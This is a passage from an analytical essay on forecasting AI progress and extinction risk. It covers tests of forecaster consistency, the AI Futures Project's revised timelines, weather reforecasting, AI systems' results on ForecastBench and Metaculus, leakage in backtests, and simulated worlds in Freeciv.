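These are expected levels rather than probabilities, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that one can't limit how far an expected value should move without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. If that is known, the squared movement should match the fall in variance. The panel's average probabilities for each level imply a variance of roughly 1.2 to 2.2 in both groups. There are about 20 periods of nine months between the first survey and the end of 2040. If panelists learn at a steady rate, each period should bring a squared movement of about 0.06 to 0.11, or a typical change of a quarter to a third of a level. The experts moved a little less than that and the superforecasters a little more, so neither change is suspicious.

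Individual answers were less steady. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, 15% raised their expected level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Those changes alone bring the average squared movement to at least 0.26, well above the 0.06 to 0.11 that steady learning would produce. Some people may have had good reasons to move in opposite directions after the same nine months of AI news, but others probably just gave a different answer than they had the year before.

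The superforecasters' rise also halved the gap between them and the experts, from 0.36 to 0.17. If superforecasters regularly drift towards the experts' forecasts on AI, they could save time by adopting those forecasts at once. One shift can't establish that they do, because everyone was reacting to the same events. The institute could test for regular drift by asking panelists what they expect to forecast in nine months. Anyone who expects to give a higher forecast then should already have raised their current one.

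### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In February 2026, Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median date for AI fully automating coding, and Lifland gave the early 2030s. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts much earlier. All of its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

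The original scenario's 2027 date was earlier than its writers' median, so it isn't directly comparable with the later dates. The February and November dates also refer to different milestones, and replacing the best researchers is harder than automating coding. Critics could easily overlook these differences and present the forecast as moving from 2027 to 2029 and back to 2027.

Dates have the same problem as levels on Silver's scale. Moving a median by two years can be a larger change for a confident forecaster than for an uncertain one. To apply the test, the group would have to report the probability of one fixed event by one fixed date in every update. Suppose an author's probability of such AI by the end of 2027 rose from 30% to 60%. The squared movement is 0.09 and uncertainty rises by 0.03, but a sound forecaster could go from 30% to 60% up to half the time. The authors also share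 evidence, chiefly an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so their agreement counts as little more than one revision.

A consistency check needs less data. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI could presumably replace the best AI researchers, so an author who gives 65% to the broad claim has to give at least 65% to the narrower claim that AI will be able to replace those researchers by then. Saying that this will "probably" happen is compatible with that minimum, but too vague to check.

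Readers won't have to rely on these tests for long. By January 2028 it should be clear whether the forecast for 2027 was right, unless governments or companies impose the slowdown that the authors excluded.

### Consistent, steady and wrong

A forecaster would pass all the tests by putting AI extinction by 2100 at 5% however the question is worded, putting survival at 95%, saying that no event before then would change the number, and repeating it every year. The conditional forecasts would average to 5%, and movement and uncertainty reduction would both be zero. Still saying 5% on 30 December 2100 would be absurd, but it would break no rule, because all of the risk could in principle lie in the last day.

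A forecaster who learns from the news can still be wrong. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, but who then interpreted every clue correctly. With 100 paths, the movement test flagged them 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% rate for people who had made no mistake. Checking whether the forecasts drifted in one direction caught them 52% of the time. But that check worked because the simulated clues eventually revealed the truth, and forecasters of extinction can't count on that.

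If two forecasters start at 0.12% and 20% and agree on how strongly each later piece of news counts as evidence, their odds will stay about 200-fold apart until the question resolves.

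## AI forecasters: replaying the past and running simulated worlds

Consistency tests can't catch a forecaster who is consistently wrong, so researchers still need to compare forecasts with outcomes. They usually have to wait for those outcomes, but weather services also test today's model on the weather of past decades. Researchers can test AI forecasters in a similar way on past events in politics, business and technology. Developers train each language model on text up to a certain date, its training cut-off, so the model shouldn't know what happened afterwards.

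### How weather services forecast the past

A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 5 of 15 runs produce more than 5 mm of rain, the uncorrected forecast is a 33% chance of that much rain. In *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) found that the uncorrected forecasts they examined for this amount of rain did worse than a forecast of its long-run frequency.

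They corrected the forecasts of a 2005 European model with reforecasts, which are forecasts of past weather by a current model:

1. The model forecast the weather from one starting date a week, from September to the start of December, in every year from 1982 to 2001. It received only the atmospheric conditions on each starting date.
2. The researchers compared those forecasts with the recorded rainfall.
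3. They fitted a formula that turns the average of the 15 runs, and how widely the runs differ, into a probability that matches how often it actually rained.
4. They tested the formula on each year after fitting it to the other 19, so that no year's rainfall helped to correct its own forecasts.

This gave 266 past forecasts to learn from for each place. That was too few for heavy rain, so the researchers added data from ten other places with a similar climate. For rain of at least 1 mm in 12 hours, corrected forecasts made 3 to 3.5 days ahead were as good as uncorrected ones made 1.5 days ahead.

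Hamill and colleagues also tried correcting the forecasts with only the last 30 days of data. This worked nearly as well as using 20 years of data for light rain, but much worse for 10 mm of rain, where a two-day forecast corrected with 20 years of data was as good as a half-day forecast corrected with 30 days. Forecasts of rarer events need more past cases to correct, and there are no past cases of AI catastrophe.

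The weather model calculates its forecasts from pressure, temperature and wind, and has no record of whether it rained on a given day in 1991. People can't take a test like this, because nobody can forget the 2008 financial crisis in order to forecast it. A language model with a training cut-off in January 2026 can forecast events from February onwards using only documents from before each event. It can also answer thousands of questions, each without memory of the others.

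### Level with the best human forecasters

AI systems have also built a track record by answering questions before anyone knew the outcome. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, includes 500 questions per round. Half are market questions from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics.

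*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over large language models. By July 2026 the lead had probably gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute could not reject the hypothesis that the best system, from Cassi AI, was as accurate as superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). Nor could it reject that hypothesis for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

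The superforecasters answered a single round in July 2024, and the AI systems answered other rounds, so the institute has to adjust for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 resolved market questions. The market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

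Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, with people and AI systems ("bots") answering the same questions at almost the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions to ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the site. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots by their results on other questions. It then combined the professionals' forecasts and, separately, the bot team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

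On those questions, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the professionals gave an event 60%, the bots gave it 50%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18.

The professionals led the bots by an average of 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, as Metaculus reported at the time, and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Their lead fell to 0.26 in summer 2026, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A 20-point lead means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would occur by chance 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935).

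Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, but nine had done so in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

### Old human forecasts and copied prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. Superforecasters usually do better in teams, but those in the 2024 comparison group worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

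The Metaculus contests avoid most of this problem, since the professionals make new forecasts every season and can discuss them. Good Judgment cited those contests in July as evidence that people were still well ahead of AI, but the last two contests no longer support that.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their forecast is due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

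Dominus measured how much the price helps, using the benchmark's own scale. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

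The test models were hardly better than a coin toss without the price, and when they were given the price, they still did worse than if they had just repeated it. Three-quarters of all leaderboard entries scored no better than repeating the price would have.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, while none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. The test puts entries at a slight disadvantage because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the prompt. Superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had also seen the earlier price, so copying it can't explain why Cassi's system did as well as they did.

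If someone only wants a forecast of next month's interest rates, it is fine for the AI to copy a good market price. Human extinction from AI has no meaningful market price to copy, so skill on that question would have to come from the forecaster's own judgement. So far there is little evidence that AI systems' judgement improves on the market.

### Why backtests flatter AI forecasters

Contests like these take months, so developers also backtest AI systems on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the system being tested.

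Testing an AI only on questions that have already resolved can reveal some of the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. The question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Any backtest on human extinction would have it too, because people can run the test only if extinction has not happened.

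Researchers who write questions from old news articles also choose them with hindsight. One question in such a data set was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple programs could answer more than 80% of that data set's yes-or-no questions correctly from clues in the questions.

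Search engines also leak information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returns the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began, because the ranking of old pages reflects later events. Models' stated training cut-off dates are not fully reliable either, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after them.

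Even a partial leak can greatly improve a forecaster's score. Suppose that, without leaked information, an AI would have given an event a 20% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.64, where lower is better. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this proportion is the same whatever the forecast would have been without the leak, and that leakage inflates scores most on surprising outcomes. A leaky backtest would therefore exaggerate an AI's ability to foresee surprises, which is what people most want from a forecaster of catastrophe.

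Researchers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its cut-off than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved after their cut-offs, so nothing could have leaked. Four of them still did significantly better on the older questions. Models know more about the world as it is just after their cut-off than as it is a year later, and in this test that legitimate advantage looks the same as a leak.

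An older model can help distinguish leaked answers from the effect of knowledge going out of date. Suppose a new model's Brier score is 0.05 better on questions from before its training cut-off than on later ones. For an older model, whose training ended before any of the questions resolved, the gap between the same two sets is 0.02. The estimated leak is then 0.03, if both models' knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. Researchers can also look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cut-off, since knowledge should go out of date gradually. Zhang and Stadie found one such drop among the leading models they tested, but no significant leak in five other models that had looked suspicious, so careful backtests are still useful.

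Short horizons are a harder problem to fix. A model with a cut-off in January 2026 can be tested by December on forecasts up to about 11 months ahead. A backtest of 25-year forecasts would need a model trained only on text from before about 2002. There is far less of that text, and the resulting model would be a poor guide to how well a current one forecasts. Weather services don't face this problem, because they correct forecasts of a few days using thousands of others of the same length.

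### Questions by the thousand

AI can also write the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company FutureSearch that starts with news articles and reports on companies. AI agents search the web, draft questions and add precise rules for deciding the answers. Other agents reject questions that are ambiguous, too easy or hard to check. In autumn 2025 the system generated 14,073 draft questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499.

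AI agents also found the answers a few months later. A human expert checked 100 of them and found four errors. Three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, which suggests that about 4% of the whole set was unusable. Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking the full set would have taken more than 300 hours.

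About 29% of the questions resolved as yes. Forecasting 29% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, a skill of about 35%.

Developers can use such questions for quick feedback. Metaculus runs two-week contests of about 60 questions that software writes and resolves. A developer who finds a fault in their AI forecaster from one contest can fix it before the next, much as rain forecasters did with their monthly results.

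Automatically generated questions could also help test whether a forecaster habitually overstates tiny risks as 1%. The test takes about a thousand questions on very unlikely events, which few organizations would pay people to write but an AI could write cheaply.

The 1,499 questions were not all independent. For example, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 84 about hurricanes and other extreme weather, and a single ceasefire or storm could settle many of them. All 1,499 were due to resolve within about three months. Bosse and colleagues sorted them into 12 topics, none of which was AI.

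### A world that can be replayed

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they had not fully understood the idea of a conditional. Experts Alexander interviewed thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected it to improve gradually. The institute is working on a new test.

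Conditional questions about the real world are hard to use as a test because history happens only once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, the institute's researchers Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) therefore use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. They give AI forecasters a written report on a game in progress, ask about its future, and then let the game continue.

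A November 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim* ran eight games with five computer-controlled civilizations up to turn 60, then saved each game and continued it 1,000 times, up to turn 210. If a civilization loses its capital in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability of that loss is about 30%.

Knowing the true probability removes most of the luck from scoring. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, researchers can calculate (p − q)², the part of the expected Brier score that the forecaster controls. They can therefore tell from a single question that a forecast of 60% was too high.

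Suppose researchers want to know whether attacking a neighbour helps a civilization become the largest. They could continue a saved game 1,000 times without interfering, then reload the save and force the attack, then reload it again and prevent the attack.

| Continuations | Number | Civilization becomes the largest |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses to attack | 200 | 60% |
| It chooses not to attack | 800 | 20% |
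| Researchers force an attack | 1,000 | 35% |
| Researchers prevent an attack | 1,000 | 26% |

The correct conditional forecasts are 60% if a civilization attacks and 20% if it doesn't. The attack itself raises the chance by only nine percentage points. The rest of the 40-point gap arises because civilizations tend to attack when they are already doing well. An AI that answers 60% and 20% when asked what an attack would cause has mistaken the conditional forecasts for the attack's effect. The game lets researchers detect this mistake, but no one can run the same check on a forecast about a ban on large training runs.

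AI forecasters may be able to approach causal questions by considering many more conditions than people can. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Asking a person about all of them would be absurd, but answering takes an AI little effort. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Freeciv would be a good place to test it.

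Forecasters can also use the game to practice with small probabilities. *ForecastBench-Sim* has a separate set of questions on events that happened in at most 5% of the continuations. An event with a 0.38% chance, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, would happen in about four of 1,000 continuations. Measuring rarer events takes more continuations, because an event that never happens in 1,000 could still have a chance of up to about 0.3%.

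*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), an early study, found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of quantities whose growth keeps speeding up but might suddenly break off, a pattern common in finance and epidemics. The models had to forecast the whole range of possible values. The result is worrying because AI progress may follow a similar pattern, so a model with a good average score on ordinary questions may still forecast AI badly.

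Skill at Freeciv also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting the real world, because the game has fixed rules and the written report covers most of what matters. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that its scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Freeciv is most useful for finding faults, because an AI that confuses conditional and causal questions in a simple game will probably also confuse them in the real world.

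### Can AI forecast AI?

AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's solution in September gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Some of the experts Alexander interviewed doubt that forecasts of AI have any special problem, and one miss can't prove them wrong. But the miss fits the record of human forecasters, who underestimated benchmark results in several separate studies.

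Instructions may contribute to the problem. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, since about 70% of questions on Metaculus resolve as no. But forecasts of AI benchmarks have usually underestimated progress, and the advice pushes them further in that direction.

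Developers could try to correct this as weather services do, by running an AI forecaster on hundreds of past questions about AI progress, measuring how far its forecasts fall short, and adjusting the new ones. Unlike a person, the system would not change between the test and the new forecast. But all the test questions would come from the few months or years since its training cut-off, so the correction could fail once the pace of progress changed. Even if it held, it wouldn't show how to adjust forecasts of extinction.

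A frozen AI forecaster could at least provide a cleaner test of whether forecasters update as predicted. Researchers could ask it how a warning sign would change its estimate of extinction risk, wait until the sign appears, and then give the same system only that news and ask again.

Researchers would also need to find out where the AI's estimate comes from. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI systems may repeat human forecasts from their training data or search results, and published estimates of AI extinction risk are easy to find. If several AI systems all give 2%, they may just be averaging the same surveys. Researchers could check by changing the numbers in the documents they give the AI, for example by replacing the tournament experts' 3% with 0.3%. If the AI's forecast also falls tenfold, the AI is repeating human opinion, and its record on other questions is no reason to trust that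 forecast more than the survey it came from.
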